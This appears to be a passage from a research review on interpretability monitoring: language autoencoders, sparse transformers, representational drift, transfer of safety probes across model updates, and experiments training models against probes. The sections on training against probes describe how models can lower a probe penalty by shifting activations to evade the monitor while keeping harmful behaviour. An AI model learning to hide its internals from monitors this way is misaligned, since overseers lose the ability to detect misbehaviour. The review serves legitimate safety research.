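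The computation NLAs require limits how widely developers can use them. Training one for Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Writing hundreds of tokens about every activation becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLAs might be able to read information stored nonlinearly, which linear probes would miss, but they warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words.

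False details are a more basic problem. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't penalise a false claim as long as the reconstructor produces the same activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent alternatives with one to four falsified claims, it won only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An explanation can therefore identify an activation perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true.

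It isn't clear whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training, but Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased. Chen limited this by modeling the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, instead of reconstructing a single one, and by training the verbalizer to write explanations under which the real activation is likely. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the method to several layers and positions at once, which addresses one of its main weaknesses in handling spread-out information. Their versions made fewer false claims and did better on auditing tests, although very long training reduced performance on some of those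 tests.

### Training with few connections

Developers can also try to prevent spreading during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few stream coordinates, which made it difficult to spread one concept over many coordinates.

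Gao and colleagues measured success by finding the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. When they instead removed only the circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance dropped sharply, so the remaining components couldn't adequately replace it.

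One circuit of only nine connections determines whether the model closes quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP layer has one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another whose sign shows which kind it is. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

A second circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close the list wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests they use a related method.

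Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero reduces ability. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. In harder tasks, concepts were still somewhat spread over several units that also had other functions.

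The gain in readability is still large. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could explain a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. Gao and colleagues have also begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between their activations, so that the sparse model can help explain the ordinary one.

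This readability depends on the native axes. Rotating the stream of a finished sparse model would leave its behaviour unchanged but make nearly all the weights that read from or write to the stream nonzero. The small circuits would still exist in the original axes, and a reader could try to recover them by searching for the rotation that makes the weights sparse again.

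## How internal codes drift with no pressure to hide

A network's internal code can change even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Many points on the solution manifold are equally good, so continued training can move a network from one to another while its outputs stay the same. Neuroscientists call a similar change in animals *representational drift*, in which neurons' responses change over days or weeks but behaviour does not. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, also uses the term for artificial networks, meaning any long-term change in the internal code after the loss or the behaviour has settled.

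### Drift in the mouse brain

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, trained five mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. The colour of the walls at the start, white or black, determined whether the mouse had to turn left or right for a reward. The next stretch looked the same in both cases, so the mouse had to remember the colour. After the mice had mastered the task, the researchers recorded neurons in the posterior parietal cortex for about a month. The task depends on this region, since suppressing activity there in other mice reduced accuracy from about 85% to just above chance.

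On any one day, different neurons were most active at different places, and together they covered the whole route. Over the following weeks, some neurons stopped responding to a particular place, some moved to another place and others began to respond. Eventually, a neuron was hardly more likely to respond at its original place than a randomly chosen neuron. On a given day, the activity of about 29% of active neurons predicted whether the mouse was on a left-turn or right-turn trial, but only about 2% of these neurons did so on every day the researchers identified them. Neurons usually gained or lost a preference for left or right trials, and rarely switched from one to the other.

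The mice performed as well as before, so the information must still have been available to the rest of the brain. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, used the same recordings to test how long a fixed reader could extract that information. Their reader was a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, like a linear probe that predicts a number. In a 4.5-metre maze, a reader fitted and tested on the same day estimated the mouse's position with an average error of 47 centimetres, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing.

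When a reader was fitted on one day and then frozen, its error grew as the test day got further away. But a single reader fitted to 7 to 10 sessions at once did only slightly worse than a separate reader for each day. Many different readers work well on one day, and a few of these also work on the others, but a researcher with only the first day's data could not have known which ones.

Rule and colleagues simulated random drift, matched to the real recordings so that single-day readers failed at the same rate on both. The best fixed reader did much worse on the simulation than on the real recordings. The real drift lay mostly along directions in which activity already varied from trial to trial. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect alignment, the drift's alignment was 0.36 with these directions and 0.15 with the directions that encoded position. The alignment with the position directions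 is small but clearly above chance, so the researchers expect any fixed reader to fail eventually.

Small updates were enough to prevent this. A reader that was continually adjusted to reduce its errors matched the best fixed reader with weight changes of about 10% per day. On the simulated random drift, it needed weight changes of 93% per day to do as well.

A decoder fitted to neural activity can also fail when the brain's own readout would not. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) simulated a network of neurons that inhibit one another, changing how easily each neuron fired but keeping every connection fixed. When one neuron became less active, its neighbours took over part of its role, so their preferred stimuli shifted. The network's built-in readout stayed accurate, while decoders fitted to one day's activity did poorly on other days. A decoder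 trained on many days came close to the best possible performance. So if a probe is fitted once and later stops working, that is only weak evidence that the later parts of a network had to adapt to a new code.

### Keeping up without labels

The self-correcting reader needed the mouse's true position. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, simulated a reader that has this kind of information only on the first day. Each simulated neuron prefers one direction, and neurons with similar preferences tend to be active together. The correlations between pairs of neurons therefore show how far apart their preferences are, but not which direction any neuron prefers, because turning every preference by the same angle leaves the correlations unchanged. The reader resolves this by assuming each neuron's preference is probably related to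 what it was the day before.

This reader stayed accurate long after a frozen one had fallen to chance, although its errors gradually built up. It lasted longer with more neurons, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons. It also did better when a few neurons changed a lot than when all of them changed a little, because a large jump stands out against unchanged neurons, while small changes look like noise.

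Micou and O'Leary then looked for such jumps in real recordings. They attributed about 74% of the changes in the parietal recordings to sudden jumps, and about 58% of those in recordings from the visual cortex. Each estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the difference between the regions may be due to chance.

A reader that has only the neurons' activity can't always tell whether the code or the outside world has changed. Researchers who study an artificial network can rule out a change in the outside world by giving the old and new versions the same inputs.

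### How training noise becomes a rotation

In artificial networks, random variation in the training examples is enough to cause drift. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out how this happens in a linear network that learns to copy its input. The hidden activation is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Training minimises

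½‖x − W₂W₁x‖² + (γ/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. As in the minimum-weight-norm solutions that Braun and colleagues described, the penalty leaves the hidden layer free only to rotate. The network trains on one example at a time with plain gradient descent, and drift arises in four steps:

1. Training brings the weights to the solution manifold. The average gradient there is zero, but the gradient for a single example usually isn't. The penalty shrinks the weights while the example enlarges them along its own direction, and these effects cancel only on average.
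2. The gradient for each example pushes the weights slightly off the manifold. The loss is higher there, so later steps bring them back. Their distance from the manifold fluctuates but doesn't keep growing.
3. While the weights are off the manifold, the gradient for the next example also has a small component along it. The loss is the same everywhere on the manifold, so nothing reverses this movement.
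4. The movements along the manifold add up to a random walk. In the hidden layer, each one rotates all the activations together by a small angle.

The fluctuations in step 2 briefly change the lengths of activations and the angles between them, but these changes average out. Only the rotation accumulates. If the inputs have n dimensions that vary independently and equally, the rate of drift is

D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

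where η is the learning rate. After t steps, an activation has typically turned by √(2Dt) radians. With three dimensions and η and γ both equal to 0.1, that is about 10 degrees after 220,000 steps. Halving the learning rate makes drift eight times slower. Two of the three factors of η come from the size of each step, and the third comes from how far the weights stray from the manifold.

A network's activations drift more slowly for inputs that occur often. In a network with many input dimensions, if one input makes up half of the training examples, the activation it produces drifts at about 46% of the rate of the others. In recordings from the piriform cortex, which processes smells, responses to familiar odours also drifted more slowly.

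Inputs that a network has learned to ignore can also cause drift. Pashakhanloo studied networks that compress n-dimensional inputs into m dimensions by keeping the directions with the most variance. Split an input x into the part r that the network keeps and the part s that it discards. Under one simple learning rule, a single example changes the weights W of a trained network by

ΔW = ηW r sᵀ

If either part is zero, the weights don't change. When both are present, the discarded part disturbs the weights even though it has no effect on the output. If the kept directions have variance 1 and the discarded ones a small variance λ, the rate of drift is about

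η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m) / 8

Doubling the variance of the irrelevant part makes drift four times as fast, and more irrelevant dimensions also speed it up. The same pattern appeared in four kinds of network. In one test, Pashakhanloo reduced images of handwritten digits to 20 dimensions and varied the width of the compressed layer. Drift first grew with the width, because the code could rotate in more directions, and then fell to zero at a width of 20, where the network discarded nothing.

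The formulas apply only to linear networks with small learning rates, but Pashakhanloo also trained a nonlinear network to report a position on a ring. Each hidden neuron came to respond to one part of the ring, and with further training many of them shifted to other parts. The similarities between hidden activations stayed the same, as they would after a rotation. The code again changed faster when the input contained more irrelevant noise.

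### A frozen probe on a model's successors

A language model's code usually can't drift while people are using it, because its weights stay fixed. It can change when a developer trains the model further, and monitors built for the old model may then stop working. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether they still work, using four base models, which are trained only to predict text. Each base model had two successors, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek had made by distillation. Distillation here meant training the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek's larger model R1.

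Tsatsos fitted linear probes on the base models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the successors. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Each probe read the average activation over the last eight tokens at one layer, and Tsatsos always tested it on types of prompt absent from its training data.

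He also measured how far the *safety direction*, which points from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones, had rotated in each successor.

| Base model | AUC on base model | Change on distilled model | Rotation | Change on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
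| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, while the AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and larger rotations weren't associated with larger losses. On prompts from OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. Small real losses are still possible, because the distilled models' 95% intervals on the main test extended down to −0.045. Tsatsos notes that these intervals understate the uncertainty, since the test rounds shared most of their training prompts.

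Frozen probes did better on the successors, where harmful and harmless prompts had become easier to separate, but probes refitted to the successors always did better still on the main test. On the Qwen2.5-14B chat model, the frozen probe reached 0.926 and the refitted one 0.951.

Distillation also didn't rotate the safety direction unusually far. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and these rotated by similar amounts.

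### Why the probe lost so little

If rotation were the only change and the noise were equal in every direction, a frozen probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the rotation angle. For the distilled models, that share would be 82% to 86%, but the frozen probes kept 88% to 98%.

Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the probe's score. Suppose the difference between the two groups is (1, 0) in the base model and (1, 0.6) in the successor. The direction has turned by 31 degrees, a cosine of 0.86, but a frozen probe that uses only the first coordinate still measures a difference of 1. A refitted probe could also use the second coordinate, but this helps little if that coordinate is noisy. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second, the frozen probe achieves 99% of the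 best possible separation.

The evidence for this explanation is thin, because it comes from four distilled models and the chat models didn't consistently keep more than the cosine predicts. The evidence is stronger that the angle between two models' safety directions is a poor predictor of whether an old probe still works, so it's better to test the probe.

### What the probes were reading

A probe that still works after an update may be measuring something less useful than its name suggests. Tsatsos compared the probes with classifiers that used only the text of the prompt. The best classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, and the probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench it had an AUC of 0.640, and the probes' advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20.

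OR-Bench includes many prompts that sound harmful but aren't. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of these, 59% to 81% of the truly harmful prompts, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes were therefore responding partly to whether a prompt sounded harmful.

On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts. Their AUC had barely changed, so the scores had probably shifted upwards as a whole. After an update, a monitor can raise many more false alarms even if it ranks prompts as well as before. Thresholds also didn't carry over from one set of prompts to another. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

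All four base models belong to the Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 series, and all the distilled models were trained with the same recipe. The study also can't show what happens after heavy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Tsatsos tried some models trained this way, but their activations were almost identical to those of the base models.

### Sparse autoencoders on chat models

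Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model often work on its chat version too. Tsatsos cites a test on Mistral-7B that replaced the chat model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. The base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model.

The same approach failed on the first version of Google's Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training, but it worked on the next version, Gemma 2 2B. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that using reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on the Gemma 2 2B base model raised the loss by 0.863 in that model and by 0.886 in the chat model. Even where transfer works, autoencoders can fail on the few tokens with extremely large activations,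 such as the marker that begins a text.

An autoencoder that performs well on average can also be less accurate on the feature that matters most for safety. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared Gemma autoencoders trained on a base model with versions trained further on chat data. The two preserved the model's predictions about equally well. But when the researchers passed the direction associated with refusal through each autoencoder, the output had a cosine similarity to the original of 0.86 for the base version and 0.98 for the chat version, which correspond to errors of about 31 and 11 degrees. Chat training teaches models when to refuse, so it isn't surprising that an autoencoder trained only on the base model represents refusal less accurately.

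### Behaviour can change long before the code

In all these cases, the internal code changed more than the behaviour that depended on it. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour more than the internal code. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every symbol had several interchangeable expansions, much like synonyms. They then continued training on text that used only half of each symbol's expansions.

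The models quickly stopped producing the deleted expansions. But when one appeared in the input, they still gave it nearly the same activation as its remaining synonyms and could use it to predict what came next. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to two kinds of movement in the weights. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if the steps all point the same way, but only about η√t if their signs are random. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for steady movement and 1/η² for random movement. With a learning rate ten times lower, steady movement should take 10 times as many steps and random movement 100 times as many.

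Training at three learning rates confirmed this. The time until the models stopped using the deleted expansions scaled as 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until the internal code changed scaled as 1/η². In another test, the loss ignored any token that the model had already made sufficiently unlikely. This stopped further suppression, but the internal code decayed on the same schedule, so noise was probably the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values slowed or prevented the decay.

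In the two-layer linear network, the drift time was instead proportional to 1/η³, where η is the learning rate. These results don't necessarily conflict, because noise in that network moves the weights along the manifold only after pushing them off it, while Adam's steps stay about the same size even when the gradient is small.

A transformer trained on English and French behaved similarly. When Luo and colleagues continued training it on English alone, it stopped writing French long before the 100th step, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after that step. The model could relearn French almost immediately before then, but much less easily afterwards. In two models that write code, the researchers found the same separation only in limited cases.

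A model can therefore stop showing a behaviour while keeping the internal code that supports it, even with no pressure to hide anything. The later drift also does more damage than a rotation would. The new training data no longer contained French or the deleted expansions, so nothing in training preserved the model's ability to process them.

### A moved code or a changed property

When an old probe gives different results on an updated model, the model may be encoding the same information differently, or it may now represent different information. For example, chat training might lead a model to treat a request as dangerous when the base model did not. A higher score from a danger probe would then be correct, and an auditor who adjusted the probe to restore the old score would hide a real change.

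The auditor can first run the old and updated models on the same ordinary text and fit a translation between their activations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found that a matrix and a shift are enough to carry many features from one language model to another. If the text is unrelated to the property the old probe detects, the translation can't simply relearn that property from examples. The auditor can then compare the old probe, the translated probe and a new probe fitted to labelled examples from the updated model.

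| Result on the updated model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The old probe fails, but the translated probe works | The code moved along with the rest of the model's code |
| Both fail, but a new linear probe works | The code for this property changed separately |
| The new linear probe fails too | The property is gone, or linear probes can't read its new form |
| The translated and new probes work, but scores differ on particular prompts | The model now represents those prompts differently |

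None of these explanations is certain. A translation fitted to ordinary text may be inaccurate along directions in which the activations hardly vary on that text, and the direction for a rare property such as deception could be one of them. The new probe needs reliable labels, which are easier to get for harmful requests than for a model's intentions. The auditor should also check how often each probe flags prompts known to be harmless.

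Other methods can help with unclear cases. *Crosscoders* learn one dictionary of features for two models at once, so researchers can see which concepts the models share and which appeared during fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. If a behaviour has disappeared, the auditor can also retrain a copy of the model on a few examples of it. Rapid relearning suggests that the internal code for the behaviour is still there.

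Auditors can also use control directions like those in Tsatsos's study, where ordinary updates rotated safety directions and unrelated ones by similar amounts. If an update turned the safety direction by 80 degrees but the control directions by only 30, general drift would be a poor explanation, and the auditor should look for something in the training that affected safety in particular.

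## What happens when a network is trained against a reader

Drift changes a network's internal code without any pressure to hide. A developer can create such pressure, usually without meaning to, by adding a probe's score to the training objective. Developers do this to remove a behaviour that is hard to judge from a model's text alone, such as lying, but the model may keep the behaviour and lose only the signal that the probe detects.

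### Two ways to lower a penalty

Suppose a linear probe gives each activation h the score z = w · h + b, and a positive score indicates a harmful response. A developer could train the model to minimise

task loss + λ × max(0, 1 + z)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty disappears once z is −1 or lower, a little to the safe side of the probe's boundary at zero.

Say that harmful responses score 2 and harmless ones −2. A harmful response then has a penalty of 3, and training can remove it in two ways:

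- The model stops writing harmful responses, so its responses score −2.
- The model writes the same responses as before, but all its activations shift in the direction opposite to w, which lowers every score by 3. Harmful responses now score −1 and harmless ones −5.

Either way the penalty is zero, so it doesn't favour better behaviour over the shift. Whenever the penalty is positive, its gradient with respect to the activation is w, so training pushes the activation along −w. The gradient doesn't indicate whether the text should change too. The outcome depends on the rest of the objective and on which change is easier to reach from the current weights.

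After the shift, harmful and harmless responses are still 4 apart, so a refitted probe would work as well as the old one did. It would be worse if the network encoded harmfulness in a way that no linear probe could detect, and the penalty doesn't discourage that either.

### Should developers train on internals at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, summed up this worry in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned it into a strict rule in 2025. Developers should train only on a model's output, never on the method that produced it or the technique used to analyse that method, because they rely on that technique to find out that the model is misbehaving. If they train on it, the model learns to defeat it, and they can no longer see the model's workings where they most need to. Mowshowitz calls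 such training "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both arguments and thinks they are right about any straightforward use of such training on language models. The only exception he allows is a future in which interpretability tools are good enough to detect every problematic thought.

The rule treats interpretability as a held-out test set, which stays informative only as long as nobody trains on it. But training only on outputs still affects the method. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may learn to produce safe-looking reasoning too. And because the output depends on the reasoning before it, training also reinforces whatever reasoning makes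 a safe-looking output more likely. These results concern text, but training on outputs also changes activations.

In February 2026 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that people should study the technique before deciding whether to forbid it. Safe models have to behave well in unusual situations where good behaviour is hard to specify. Some of what matters may be easier to specify through internals, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it could tell that someone was watching. Nanda also points out that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for what developers want. Nanda thinks nobody has yet established the facts that would determine whether this is acceptable for outputs but not for internals.

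Nanda doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and so also questions how good the test set is. Training against a reader doesn't have to lead to evasion, because gradient descent tends to learn whatever is easiest. If the desired behaviour is easy to learn, evading the reader only has to be harder than learning it.

Nanda is particularly worried about training against a probe that is refitted every hundred steps or so. A model that evades a frozen probe can probably still be read with a new one. Repeated refitting would probably change behaviour more effectively, but it also pushes the model to become unreadable by any probe, and Nanda expects that enough refitting would eventually make it so.

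Critics replied that this misplaces the burden of proof, because AI companies will use a method that seems to work unless somebody has already shown that it causes obfuscation, and they may have no uncompromised detector left to check with. Nanda thought leading companies would not do this soon because adapting their training systems would be too much trouble, though others in the discussion estimated that it would take a few days of work. The company Goodfire aims to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each training example. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a post from July 2026, reports that Goodfire announced a private beta of its platform, Silico, along with a demonstration that used probes as rewards. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, from April, tentatively favours more openness to training on such proxies, while accepting that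 this partly optimises for misbehaviour that is harder to see.

### An experiment with frozen and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) tested the version that worries Nanda most. The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse harmful requests, and a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct modified so that it no longer refuses them. The dishonesty experiments used Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-14B.

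The probes supplied the only signal in favour of better behaviour. Nobody showed the models examples of refusals to imitate. Each training step went as follows:

1. The model wrote responses to eight prompts associated with the unwanted behaviour and eight ordinary ones.
2. The probes scored the activations at every token of these responses, in one layer for harmfulness and in 16 layers for dishonesty.
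3. Training adjusted a set of small additions to the model's weights in order to reduce the loss.
4. The researchers either left the probes frozen or updated them to fit the changed model.

At each layer the loss was

L = L_probe + β L_KL

L_probe = average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(h))

where zₖ is the score from probe k. L_KL measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have moved from those of the original model, so it protects the model's other abilities. The weight β was 4 or 16.

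The simplest detector was a single linear probe. The most complex one computed nonlinear features ReLU(Eh + e) from the activation and applied 16 linear probes to them. It flagged a token if any probe's score was positive. The researchers call this detector a polytope because the activations it doesn't flag lie in a region of feature space bounded by flat faces.

Updating a probe required no new labels. After each training step, the researchers ran the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses from an existing dataset through the current model and continued fitting the probe to the new activations.

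They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores a response from 0 to 1 by how much it would help someone with a harmful request. With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero while the average score on 100 test prompts stayed above 0.40 for every model and detector. With updated probes, harmfulness fell much further. The table gives scores on 40 other prompts and the AUC of new linear probes that the researchers fitted after training.

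| Model and detector | Harmfulness before | After frozen probes | After updated probes | New probe's AUC before | After frozen probes | After updated probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, linear | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Mistral, polytope | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Llama, linear | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Llama, polytope | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

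For each run, the researchers picked the least harmful saved version that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

Training against updated probes also made Qwen more honest on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to lie and checks whether its answer contradicts what it says without the pressure. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with the nonlinear polytope and 0.75 with a polytope of linear probes. After training, new linear probes detected dishonesty in held-out examples with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before.

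### Why updating made a difference

The frozen linear probe failed much as in the example with scores of 2 and −2. Scores for harmful and harmless responses fell together until the harmful ones dropped below the fixed boundary, but the two groups stayed separable throughout. Such a shift might not show up in AUC, but checking how often a monitor flags known harmful examples would reveal it immediately.

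Updating makes the shift useless. If every score falls by 3, refitting the probe raises b by 3, and the harmful responses have a penalty of 3 again at the next step. To lower the penalty for longer, the model has to do one of the following:

- write responses that really are less harmful
- encode its own harmful responses differently from the labelled ones that the researchers use for refitting
- make harmful and harmless responses hard for this kind of probe to tell apart

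Harmfulness dropped a lot, which is evidence that the models mostly changed what they wrote. The AUC of the new probes is evidence that the models didn't make the two kinds of response indistinguishable, at least within the 50 steps of training.

During training, the updated linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from where they started. The internal code may have changed less than this suggests, because a probe's weights can differ a lot even when the code hasn't changed. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted ten probes for toxic text to different samples of 500 responses from one unchanged model. The average cosine between the probes' weights was 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. In thousands of dimensions, many directions separate two groups almost equally well. Differences between samples can't explain the rotation in the September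 study, where the updated probes always used the same labelled responses, but some of it may still be movement between directions that work almost equally well. Tsatsos measured 17 to 35 degrees after ordinary updates, but that was the angle between average differences in activations, so the two results are hard to compare.

### What the models wrote instead

A probe penalty rules out some activations without specifying what a good response would be. In the harmfulness experiments, the trained models rarely refused openly, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses in the selected versions with updated probes. Some responses interpreted the request in a harmless sense. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken. Other responses appeared to comply but contained only placeholders or invented commands that do nothing.

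A large share of responses, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text, such as a sentence repeated over and over or a list of bare numbers. These responses get low harmfulness scores because nobody could use them, so the scores in the table overstate how well the models learned to handle harmful requests. The damage was mostly confined to harmful requests. The models refused at most 6% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, and they kept most of their other abilities.

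The honesty results are better evidence that the method can produce the intended behaviour, because Qwen's answers stayed coherent and on topic. When told to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and documents, while the trained model replied that the fossil evidence was overwhelming. The trained model's reply included doubtful details about the history of the fossils, but MASK doesn't penalise such mistakes because it measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs.

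The reduction in harmfulness was also fragile. When the researchers trained the Llama models further on 400 ordinary conversations, none of them harmful, the harmfulness score of the polytope version rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained to refuse, stayed at 0.12 after the same training. The researchers suggest that later training easily overrides the small additions to the weights, but they did not test this. Whatever the cause, a developer who used this method early in training could lose its benefit later.

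### How much the new probes prove

In the main test, the researchers fitted and tested the new probes on responses from existing datasets, which the trained models read but did not write. A high AUC there shows that a probe can still distinguish harmful from harmless text using a model's activations. It doesn't show that a probe would detect a harmful plan behind an innocent-looking response, because the datasets contain no such cases from the trained models.

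The probes may be partly detecting wording. When the researchers fitted a new probe to a Llama model and ran it over one of that model's harmless "bomb" recipes, the word "bomb" received the highest scores. They present this as evidence that the concept remains detectable, but the result fits equally well with a probe that responds to alarming words, as the probes in Tsatsos's study partly did.

On three other sets of harmful and harmless responses, new probes reached an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00, at most 0.06 lower than on the original model. On MASK, the benchmark where honesty improved most visibly, new dishonesty probes scored only 0.69 to 0.72, but probes were already weak there before training, at 0.73.

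The results don't settle Nanda's worry about repeated refitting, because training lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty, and the KL term kept the models close to their starting points. The researchers also tried fitting a new probe from scratch after every step. This reduced harmfulness about as well, but some later layers became harder to read. The best layer still gave an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90, so a reader who could choose the layer lost little. But Nanda predicted this kind of change, and longer training could show whether it spreads.

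*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* leaves robustness under stronger optimisation an open question. Harmfulness stayed low under two standard ways of getting models to comply with harmful requests, but neither was adapted to the probes. The paper acknowledges earlier work showing that optimising specifically against activation-based defences can defeat them.

These results weaken the strict version of Mowshowitz's rule. Training against a probe doesn't always make a property unreadable, and training against frozen probes, which were the easiest to evade, left the property fully readable to a new probe. But Mowshowitz is most concerned with capable models under strong pressure, and in these experiments the pressure was brief and the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

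### When the penalty can't reach the activations

In the September study, the gradient passed through the probe into the model's activations, so training could change them directly to evade the probe. Developers can also use a probe only to judge responses, which changes how a model would have to evade it.

Byrnes describes an extreme version, modelled on the human brain, in which beliefs and desires occupy separate parts that learn in different ways. A reader could examine the beliefs and use what it finds to train only the desires. Since the training signal never adjusts the part being read, it doesn't directly make that part harder to read. Language models have no such division. Byrnes also later added that the protection is incomplete. The reward can still reinforce a deceptive plan that escapes the reader, if one ever occurs by chance.

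Wehner and Fritz compared direct and indirect uses of a probe in training. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model without safety training, to respond to toxic online comments, and used a separate text classifier to decide which responses were toxic. In the indirect version, the original model wrote five responses to each prompt. They used a probe to pick the least and most toxic, then trained the model to prefer the least toxic. For comparison, they also ran a version that used the text classifier to pick the pairs. In the direct version, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalising the probe's score on the model's activations, much as in the September study with frozen probes.

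| Training | Signal against toxicity | Toxic responses | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| Preference pairs | one probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Preference pairs | ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |
| Imitation | none | 38% | 0.958 |
| Imitation | one probe | 35% | 0.973 |
| Imitation | ten probes | 35% | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of responses were toxic. The direct penalty prevented only a little of the increase caused by imitating toxic comments. It lowered the AUC of the single probe it used from 0.974 to 0.942, but new probes did as well as before. As in the September study, the scores seem to have fallen together, so resetting the threshold restored much of the accuracy.

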